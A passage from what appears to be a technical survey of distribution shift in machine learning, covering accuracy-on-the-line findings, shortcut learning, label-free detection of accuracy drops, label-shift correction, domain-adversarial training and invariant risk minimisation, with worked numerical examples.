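Another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, does not follow the line. Models trained on it detect tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, and the target images come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. One possible cause is that many images come from the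 same slide, so the test examples are not independent. When they imitated this with near-copies of CIFAR-10 test photographs, target accuracy also became more erratic.

### Why the points might form a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line appears. There are two equally common labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Inputs with label y follow a bell curve in d dimensions, with centre yμ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

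Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

Under the target distribution, the centre becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. If training did not depend on Δ, then θ and Δ are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the term with Δ nearly vanishes. What remains is

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy),

with an error that shrinks like 1/√d. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

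The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data breaks down when the data's spread changes by different factors in different directions. Suppose two classes are centred at ±1 on one feature, with a variance of 1, and at ±0.1 on another, with a variance of 0.01. A model that uses only the first feature and a model that uses only the second are both Φ(1) = 84% accurate. If the new data have added random noise with a variance of 0.03 on both features, the first model's accuracy hardly changes, but the second's falls to Φ(0.1/√0.04) = Φ(0.5) = 69%. If the noise variance were instead three times each feature's original variance, or 3 for the first and 0.03 for the second, both models' accuracy would fall to 69%.

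Miller and colleagues tested this on photographs. Adding independent noise to each pixel gave an R² of 0.44, as in the table. When the noise had the same pattern of variances and correlations as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. The model is far simpler than real images, but this experiment could have shown its prediction to be wrong.

### Effective robustness

If most models lie on a line, a method that makes models more robust should lift them above it. Effective robustness is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its source accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

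new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scores 80% on the original test set should therefore score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 75%, its effective robustness is 6.4 points. A model that drops from 85% to 74.2% has lost less accuracy than most, but its effective robustness is zero because 74.2% is exactly what its original score predicts.

High effective robustness does not make a model the best choice. A model that scores 60% on the original test set and 56% on the new one is 9.6 points above the line, but it is much less accurate on both than the model that scores 85% and 74.2%.

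### When the better model does worse

Raising accuracy on familiar data does not always help on new data. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found several real datasets in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that this can happen when models memorise mistakes in the training labels.

In one experiment, networks learned to tell apart 30 kinds of object in satellite images. The researchers had linked the kind of object to the region of the world in the training images, so the networks could use region as a shortcut. They had also corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. With clean labels, higher accuracy on familiar data went with higher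 accuracy on new data, despite the shortcut. This positive relation also held, though more weakly, when the labels were noisy but training stopped before the networks had memorised them. The researchers trained more than 400 networks in total, and found the same reversal with coloured digits when the share of wrong labels was high enough.

To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that identify that example but are otherwise irrelevant. Suppose a positive score means the right answer, and the useful features give a typical example a score of 1. The model also puts a weight of 0.01, positive or negative, on each of 1,000 irrelevant features. On familiar data, these features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so together they change the score by about 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.3, which is rarely enough to change the answer. If every irrelevant feature shifts by 0.2 on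 new data in the direction that lowers the score, together they subtract 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, and the typical score falls to −1.

If the features moved in directions unrelated to the weights, most of the changes would cancel and the score would change by only about 0.06. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem assumes that the shift is aligned against the weights, while the model that produces a line assumes that the two are independent. Sanyal and colleagues argue that exact independence is unlikely, and that a slight alignment is enough if there are many irrelevant features. With 1,000 features, the alignment would have to be half as strong as in the example to bring the score to zero.

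More training data may not improve accuracy on shifted data, because the number of wrong labels grows with the dataset. In a simulation with linear models and noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. It is less clear how often this matters in practice, since the simulation's noise rate of 0.5 is extreme and developers often stop training early.

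### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data in these benchmarks. This could be good news, because if shortcuts did serious harm, the models that exploited them best should have done worst on new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks show no such harm because their shortcuts still work in the target data.

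In the cows and camels example, one model uses only shape and is right 85% of the time everywhere. Another uses only the ground and is right whenever an animal stands on its usual ground, which is 90% of the time in the source data. If 88% of the animals in a target benchmark stand on their usual ground, the ground model is still more accurate, so the models rank the same on familiar and new data, as they usually do. If the share is 60%, the ranking reverses. Only the second benchmark would show that the ground model relies on a shortcut.

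Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the line. If those datasets are representative, shortcuts may rarely fail in practice, but a rare failure can be serious. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly by the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Such a model could miss patients who have not been treated yet and urgently need a diagnosis.

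The choice of test set matters for text too. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked question-answering test sets against known shortcuts in the models and found that the sets differed vastly in how well they measured robustness to those shortcuts.

A benchmark that shows the linear trend overall may still contain large groups of examples that do not follow it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with up to 4,200 models per dataset. They selected the examples from the new data for which the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was lowest, then checked the result on models not used in the selection. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

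Accuracy on familiar data can correlate positively with accuracy on new data overall, even if the correlation is negative for most of the new data. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy on familiar data and model B has 90%. On 77% of the new images, A gets 75% right and B gets 72%. On the rest, A gets 60% right and B gets 95%. Overall, B is more accurate on the new images, with 77.3% right compared with 71.6% for A.

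The size of these groups varied by dataset. In one that shifts from photographs and paintings to sketches, a clearly negative correlation was possible for only 250 of 3,929 images. For online comments, it was possible for 25,000 of 52,823. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the method was not simply finding hard cases. Choosing the images farthest from the source in the features of CLIP, a large image model, often gave a positive correlation, so this measure of distance did not reliably find the groups either.

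However, the evidence that shortcuts cause the reversal is indirect. Concept shift could also cause it without any shortcut. If two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently, a model that learns the first hospital's convention more accurately will score worse on those cases at the second. A hospital also cannot use the method to find its own problem cases until it has labelled its data.

### Tables and images

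An image usually contains what a person needs to label it, so a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when a new camera changes the pixels. A row in a table, however, may omit something that affects the label, and Reddy and colleagues consider such hidden causes common in real data. For example, if a table for predicting income has no column for local wages, the relation between the inputs and income can change between regions.

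Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts*, examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. They found that the most common kind was a change in how labels relate to inputs. Conclusions drawn from covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, may not hold when that relation changes, so they also built WhyShift, a set of test cases labeled by the kind of shift in each.

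Results differ on TableShift, another benchmark for tables. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. In each task, the new data come from a different group, such as other schools or regions. The benchmark includes only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy. The losses ranged from 1.3 points, for predicting high incomes in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

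Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Some tasks are easier than others on both kinds of data, which would produce a correlation across tasks even if accuracy on familiar data did not predict which model was best on new data for a given task. The 0.81 is therefore weaker support for accuracy on the line than it may seem.

The loss of accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how often each label occurs, and the four tasks with the largest changes also had the four largest losses. But Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the loss and their measure of concept shift, which fits poorly with the results from WhyShift.

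As with the earlier screening tests, a change in label frequency can alter a model's accuracy on its own if sensitivity and specificity differ. But such a change does not establish pure label shift. If an unrecorded cause makes an outcome more common among people with the same recorded data, both the label frequency and P(y | x) change. The two benchmarks may disagree partly because these two changes can occur together, and partly because of the choice of datasets and measures.

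TableShift also shows why reducing the drop in accuracy between familiar and new data is a poor goal by itself. Several methods designed for robustness had smaller drops than ordinary training, but mainly because they were less accurate on familiar data. No method was consistently more accurate on new data than standard models built from decision trees.

### Why did CLIP do better?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify photographs using only the names of the categories, without training on labelled examples. Its accuracy was far above the line for earlier models on several variants of ImageNet, but only slightly above it in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Miller and colleagues.

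*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, captions during training, text prompts during use, and the training objective. It found that the variety of the images was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. For example, training on ImageNet photographs together with their original Flickr captions did not produce CLIP's robustness.

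That raised the question of whether CLIP had already seen images like the sketches and paintings used to test it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed images from a web collection until the remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's were. CLIP models trained on the rest did worse on some test sets but still performed well overall. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions, and trained models on one style at a time. They found that training images in the same style as the test images explained a significant part of the performance. The two results are compatible if a model needs to have seen drawings, but not ones that closely resemble the test drawings.

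*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reached a similar conclusion using 33 datasets scored by how unfamiliar they were. After further training on ImageNet, CLIP did markedly worse on the more unfamiliar datasets.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures* met the same difficulty when it tested models trained on images and text from the web. Among these models, higher accuracy on the familiar data went with higher accuracy even on the hidden groups where the other models had shown the reverse. The correlation was 0.94 for the chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because the web-trained models had received no explicit training on either the "familiar" or the "new" images, and both may have been equally new to them. It is also possible that both were in the models' training data, since many of the datasets are public.

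## Can a drop in accuracy be detected without labels?

A hospital that starts using a model often has no labels for its new patients, so it may watch for changes in the inputs instead. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested whether such changes reveal a loss of accuracy. They ran a classifier that detects tumours in tissue images, without retraining it, on the Camelyon17 images from five hospitals. Hospitals 1 to 3, which share a type of scanner, served as the reference. Hospitals 4 and 5 each use a different type.

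For each distance measure, Guan and Zhou measured how far random batches of 5,000 reference images were from the whole reference set. They then divided the distances of the new hospitals' batches by this baseline.

| Compared with the reference | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 times the baseline | about 25 times the baseline |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times the baseline | about 270 times the baseline |
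| Change in the classifier's AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far data lie from a centre in units of their usual spread. By this measure hospital 5 is twice as far away as hospital 4, yet the classifier did slightly better there than on the reference images. At hospital 4 it lost half of the range between a perfect AUC and guessing. (The multiples depend on the batch size, because a smaller batch differs more from its own dataset by chance and so raises the baseline.)

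### Harmful and harmless shifts

Guan and Zhou call the distance between inputs an unsigned measure because it grows with any change, good or bad. The screening test described earlier errs on 5% of young people and 20% of old people, so its error rate is 12.5% at a clinic that sees equal numbers of both. The error rate falls to 8% if the share of young people rises to 80%, and rises to 17% if that share falls to 20%. In both cases, the total variation distance from the original mix is 0.3.

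Suppose that each input has one correct label, which does not change, and let M be the set of inputs that a model h gets wrong. Then

R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = Q(M) − P(M).

Only the probability of M affects accuracy, whereas total variation can also reflect changes unrelated to the model's mistakes. For example, a new scanner can change the colours of every image without making more of them hard to classify.

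Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the model. In the Camelyon17 benchmark, where the target images come from Hospital 5, models that were equally accurate on images from their training hospitals differed widely in accuracy on the target images. Guan and Zhou's classifier, which was trained on other pathology images, performed well on images from the same hospital.

### Confidence

A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and the highest one is its confidence. Guan and Zhou averaged 2·|p − 0.5| over the images, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. This average is 0 if the classifier is always undecided and 1 if it is always certain. Compared with the reference, the average fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at hospital 4 and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at hospital 5, so it changed in the same direction as the AUC. This is encouraging, but there were only two hospitals, and the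 twenty batches from each are not twenty independent tests.

Average thresholded confidence turns confidence into an estimate of accuracy. Developers first choose a threshold on labelled source data so that the share of examples above it equals the model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets eight out of ten source examples right, with these confidences:

0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.65, 0.55

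A threshold of 0.75 leaves eight examples above it. The confidences on ten new, unlabelled examples are

0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.81, 0.78, 0.72, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52.

Five of these exceed 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 50%.

A simpler method, called difference of confidences, uses only average confidence. Here the average falls from 84% to 75%, which suggests that accuracy has also fallen nine points, from 80% to 71%. The two methods give very different estimates from the same outputs because they make different assumptions. Thresholding assumes that the number of low-confidence examples still matches the number of errors, while the simpler method assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence.

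Both assumptions fail when a model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them may label a camel on grass as a cow, with the same confidence it has for a real cow.

### Agreement between models

If models' accuracies on familiar and new data follow a line, fitting that line requires labels from the new data. Agreement between models can sometimes replace these labels, because counting how often two models give the same answer requires no labels, and rates of agreement often follow nearly the same line.

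Suppose one pair of models agrees on 84% of familiar images and 69% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 97.7% and 93.3%. On the probit scale, these are drops from 1 to 0.5 and from 2 to 1.5, so the line through the two pairs subtracts 0.5. If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 93.3% accuracy on familiar images (1.5 on the scale) should have about 84% accuracy on new ones (1.0). But if all the models identify animals by the ground they stand on, they will agree that a camel on grass is a cow, and the estimate will be too high.

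### How well do the estimates work?

*ODP Bench* (2025) compared ten methods, including these three, on 1,444 models and 29 target datasets. For each dataset, it ranked the models by predicted accuracy and by actual accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The benchmark counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

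| Target data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Objects on new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from hospital 5 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

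On the four datasets with artificial corruptions, 24 of the 40 correlations were above 0.7, compared with fewer than a third on the 25 datasets with natural shifts. Thresholded confidence and agreement did better than most methods, and each was effective on 16 of those 25 datasets. A developer would still need to know in advance whether the chosen method would be effective on a new dataset.

Shortcuts seem to be an important cause of the failures. In CelebA, a collection of face photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women. When the target is blond men, models tend to answer "not blond" with high confidence, and none of the ten methods was effective. The shift in NICO++ is also large, but it mainly affects the backgrounds, and the relation between input and label changes little. The benchmark paper also reports a test of five methods on single categories from a collection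 of photographs and drawings, where no such shortcut was involved, and the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

These correlations measure how well a method compares many models on one dataset. A hospital that monitors one model needs to know when that model's accuracy changes. Confidence can rise and fall with one model's accuracy even if it is a bad way to compare models, so the weak result for confidence at hospital 5 does not contradict Guan and Zhou.

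Training curves may help predict a drop in accuracy before anyone collects new data. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks on digits in which one coloured pixel revealed the label. A simple predictor used recent training behaviour to judge whether accuracy on digits without the pixel was about to fall behind. It was right in 74% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but in only 58% for a different type of network.

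### Looking for models that disagree

Several models can fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new data. When this happens, the training data do not determine which answer is right, and the model in use may be wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg used this idea to bound a model's error. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used it for an alarm called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025).

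One method uses a network whose last layer has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed ones. Drawing from this distribution gives many slightly different versions of the model with little computation. Before the model goes into use, the method measures how often each version disagrees with the main model on a batch of held-out source data and records the highest rate. It repeats this for many batches. In use, it does the same with a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds 90% of the recorded ones. For example, if the highest rate was below 12% in nine out of ten source batches, a new batch with a highest rate of 20% would set off the alarm.

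An older method, Detectron, trains new models to disagree on each incoming batch, so unlike D3M, it needs the original training data at the hospital. The table shows how often each method detected a shift that had lowered accuracy.

| Shift | D3M, 10 new cases | D3M, 50 new cases | Detectron, 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images (Camelyon17) | 89% | 99% | 96% |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 74% | 83% |
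| Heart disease, other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 82% |

D3M's results for heart disease varied widely between runs. With 50 cases, an ordinary classifier trained to tell old data from new data detected the heart disease shift 98% of the time but the CIFAR-10 shift only 4% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 did worse as the share of patients outside that age range grew, and D3M and every other method they tried detected this.

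If the correct rule has not changed and belongs to the hypothesis class, a complete search for disagreement would detect a drop in accuracy, because the correct rule fits the old data and disagrees with the model more often on the new data. But more disagreement does not prove that accuracy has fallen. The paper's lemma for this direction requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation between the old and new inputs. No rate can rise by more than the total variation itself, so no actual shift meets the condition. Only experiments can show whether D3M avoids raising an alarm when accuracy is unaffected.

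### Fourteen shifts in tables

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests many detectors on both harmful and harmless shifts. It studies foundation models for tables, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which learn from millions of artificial tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, these models predict labels for the new rows without further training.

Their own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to still predict correctly on a small set of labelled source rows, but to make predictions that differ from its original ones on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the source, these goals conflict, and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can change its predictions on them without affecting those on the labelled rows, so the loss on the labelled rows falls. CALD raises an alarm when that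 loss is unusually low.

The researchers called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

| Method | Alarm when the shift was harmful | No alarm when it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A version of MMD | 94% | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 13% |
| The model's confidence | 95% | 45% |
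| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

MMD detected harm mainly because it raised an alarm in nearly every case. On census income data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm every time, while CALD never did. However, CALD's average advantage over plain confidence is modest and appears with only one of the two networks. Its learning rate in the main experiment was also chosen using data known to have shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

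Some of the false alarms may be useful. For example, CALD nearly always raised an alarm on a set of bank customers for whom accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for "harmful". Other false alarms occurred when a shift moved many inputs, but not into the set M, which CALD cannot observe. Nguyen and colleagues think the remaining false alarms reflect a realistic limit on what monitors of this kind can achieve without labels.

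### Reproducing the shift on old data

A developer who knows what has changed can imitate the change on old data, where the labels are known. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the cause of the change matters, using the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or because a database fault has replaced some listening times with zero, in which case the subscribers haven't changed.

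Importance weighting imitates a real change in customers by giving more weight to customers in the old data who listened little. Optimal transport imitates a fault by matching new records to old ones and keeping the old labels. The table gives the average error of each estimate of the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

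| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The database failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, each method did worse than assuming no change. Leest and colleagues therefore imitate both causes in the old data. If system logs show that a quarter of customer profiles failed to load, they delete a quarter of the old profiles. They then weight the old customers using only the columns that the fault did not affect, run the model and compare its predictions with the known labels. For missing data in the music service, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points with this method, 4.9 with importance weighting alone and 13.5 when assuming no change.

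The researchers simulated the faults and mostly assumed that they were already known from the logs, which made the test easier than real monitoring. In a twelve-week example, the method still missed a sharp drop in accuracy in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The cause was not one of the simulated faults, and the labels that would have revealed the drop took 37 days to arrive.

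### When inputs and outputs stay the same

Suppose a blood value determines whether a patient is ill, and a model gets every case right. Then the disease changes, and the 40% of patients with low blood pressure now have a 50% chance of being ill, regardless of their blood value. The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, but the distribution of patients' measurements stays the same. Any distance between the old and new input distributions is therefore 0, and the model's confidence and the rate at which any two models agree are also unchanged.

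*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs several examples of this kind, in which a previously irrelevant variable begins to affect the label. As with the swapped labels of cats and dogs, no method can detect such a change without some new labels.

### What a small labelled sample buys

If a random sample of new cases is labelled, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to Q under any kind of shift, including concept shift. At 95% confidence, 100 labels give the model's new accuracy to within 13.6 percentage points, 400 to within 6.8 and 1,600 to within 3.4. A hundred labels are therefore enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of five points. The sample has to be random because the patients whom doctors choose to follow up may be unusually hard or easy cases.

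Guaranteeing reliability for each class separately takes more labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that return a set of possible labels, which should include the right one equally reliably for every class. With K classes and a permitted error of ε, the number of labels needed grows like K · ln K / ε². Rare classes increase the number further. If 1% of patients are ill, finding 100 ill patients requires sampling about 10,000 patients at random.

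Unlabelled data are still useful when some labels are available. In simulations of concept shift, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that adding unlabelled data to a small labelled sample made a test considerably more likely to detect the shift.

Labels can also help explain a drop in accuracy. Suppose the screening test's error rate rises from 8% at the old clinic to 25% at a new one, where only 20% of people are young. Measured with labels, the error rate is still 5% for the young but has risen from 20% to 30% for the old. If neither group's error rate had changed, the new mix of ages would have raised the overall rate to 17%. The mix therefore accounts for 9 points of the 17-point increase, and the higher error rate among the old accounts for the other 8.

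In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) make this division for subgroups as well as for the average. They studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly, using about 7,000 labelled patients from each of two hospitals. Accuracy was 6.1% lower at the new hospital on average, but 15.4% lower in a subgroup that made up 42% of its patients. Their tests pointed to one input, the number of earlier emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After correcting this, they no longer detected a significant drop in any subgroup from the change in inputs.

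## What does each remedy assume stays the same?

When the data change, developers can sometimes correct a model without waiting for new labels. Every such method assumes that some part of the old data has not changed. Importance weighting, for example, relies on the relation between input and label staying the same. Other methods rely on the symptoms of a disease, certain features or the pace of change, and most of them can do harm when the assumption is false.

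### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A clinic takes the screening test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to a new site, where 10.8% of people test positive. Many of these positives are false, so the prevalence must be lower. If a share π of the people are ill, the share of positives is

0.9 · π + 0.1 · (1 − π) = 0.108,

which gives π = (0.108 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.01, or 1%. The clinic has estimated the prevalence without diagnosing anyone.

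Epidemiologists used this idea in the 1960s. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for any classifier and any number of labels:

Q(prediction i) = Σⱼ P(prediction i | label j) · Q(label j)

Developers measure the rates P(prediction i | label j) on held-out source data and count how often the model predicts each label at the new site. This gives as many equations as there are unknown label frequencies.

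The next step is to correct the model. If prevalence was 10% at the old site and is 1% at the new one, ill people are now 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 times as common and healthy people are 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as common. Lipton and colleagues retrain the model with the training examples weighted by these ratios, which may have little effect on a large network. Developers can also correct a predicted probability directly by multiplying the odds of illness by 0.1/1.1 = 1/11. A positive result that used to mean a 50% chance of illness (odds of 1 to 1) now means odds of 1 to 11, or 8.3%, the same figure as in the first table on label shift.

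The method works only if every label at the new site also occurs in the source data and the classifier can tell the labels apart. With 10,000 people at the new site, sampling error alone leaves the prevalence uncertain, between about 0.2% and 1.8%. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the divisor would be 0.1 instead of 0.8, and the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

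The main assumption is label shift itself, which means that ill people must look the same at both sites, and so must healthy people. Suppose the true prevalence is 1% but specificity has dropped to 85%, perhaps because another common illness affects the test. Then 15.8% of people test positive, and the formula gives a prevalence of 7.2%. If specificity has instead risen to 94.5%, the formula gives −4.6%. The clinic can tell that a negative prevalence is wrong, but it could easily accept 7.2% because that figure is plausible.

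Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when the assumption does not hold. That is risky, as the 7.2% illustrates. To check the assumption, they propose weighting the old inputs by the estimated label ratios and testing whether they then match the new inputs. This can work for X-rays or full medical records, but not for a single positive or negative result, because some prevalence will reproduce almost any share of positives.

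### Features that look alike in both datasets

Ben-David and colleagues bound the target error using the source error, the divergence between the inputs, and λ, the combined error of the best single model. Developers can reduce the first two without target labels. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues do this in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) by training three networks together. The first turns each input into features. From those features, the second predicts the label and the third predicts which dataset the input came from. The second and third networks are each trained to reduce their own errors. The first is also trained to reduce label errors, but it receives the third network's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns features that make the datasets harder to tell apart.

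The table gives accuracy on target images. The last column shows the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on labelled target images.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Adversarial training | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, then the same over photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-made numbers, then real house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| House numbers, then handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
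| Computer-made traffic signs, then real ones | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These are large gains, and for house numbers the method closed almost 80% of the gap between no adaptation and training on target labels. But it failed when adapting from handwritten digits to house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. On Amazon reviews, average accuracy over twelve pairs of departments rose only from 76.1% to 76.3%.

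*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the method appears to succeed but every target prediction is wrong. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and are labelled 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and are labelled 1 below 1½. A simple rule that predicts 1 only between −½ and 1½ is correct for all of them.

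If the feature network now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No classifier can tell them apart, so the divergence is zero. The source input −0.2 and the target input 1.8 both become 0.8, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. The same conflict occurs at every other point, so a model with no errors on the source is wrong on every target input, and λ has risen from 0 to 1.

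Another feature network could turn each target input x into 2 − x. The features would match just as well, but the labels would match too, so the target error would be zero. The source labels and unlabelled target inputs give no reason to choose one network over the other. The method works only if training happens to pair each group in the source with the right group in the target. That is plausible for digits over a new background, but much less so for digits in an entirely different style.

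For smaller datasets, Ganin and colleagues choose their settings with a check that needs no target labels. They label the target data with the model, train a second model on those labels, and test it on the source data. In the counterexample, a second model that pairs the inputs in the same way as the first would get a perfect score, because its errors would cancel out the first model's.

Matching features also causes errors when the label frequencies differ. If half of the source patients are ill but only a tenth of the target patients are, a model whose features have the same distribution in both datasets flags the same share of patients in both. Its error rates on the two datasets then add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. In their experiments on three collections of digits with different label frequencies, accuracy on the target peaked within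 ten training iterations and then slowly fell. Accuracy on the source kept rising, so a developer without target labels would not have known when to stop training.

### Relations that hold in every training environment

Data often come from several places or periods, and comparing them can show which relations are stable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls each place or period an environment. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the background is an unstable clue. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training, which destroys this information.

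A version of their main example concerns the length of a hospital stay, y, measured as a difference from the average. It depends on the severity of the illness, x₁, plus random variation. The bill, x₂, equals the length of the stay plus a little noise of variance 1. If x₁ and the random variation in y both have variance σ², the best prediction from both inputs is

ŷ = x₁ / (σ² + 1) + x₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1).

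The weights are 0.09 and 0.91 at a hospital with σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 at one with σ² = 20. A model that uses severity alone gives it a weight of 1 at both. This model is less accurate at those two hospitals, but it still works at a third that charges everyone a flat fee.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ such that the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise an approximation:

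Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + c · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and w multiplies the model's output. If the slope is zero in every environment, scaling the predictions up or down would not lower the risk in any of them. The constant c sets how much this condition counts compared with accuracy. In simulations with three environments, the method recovered the weights of the true causes better than ordinary training did, in most cases by orders of magnitude.

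Arjovsky and colleagues also designed an image task that has become a standard test. The task is to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. A model that uses only the digit's shape is 75% accurate in all three, while one that uses only the colour averages 85% in training and falls to 10% in the test.

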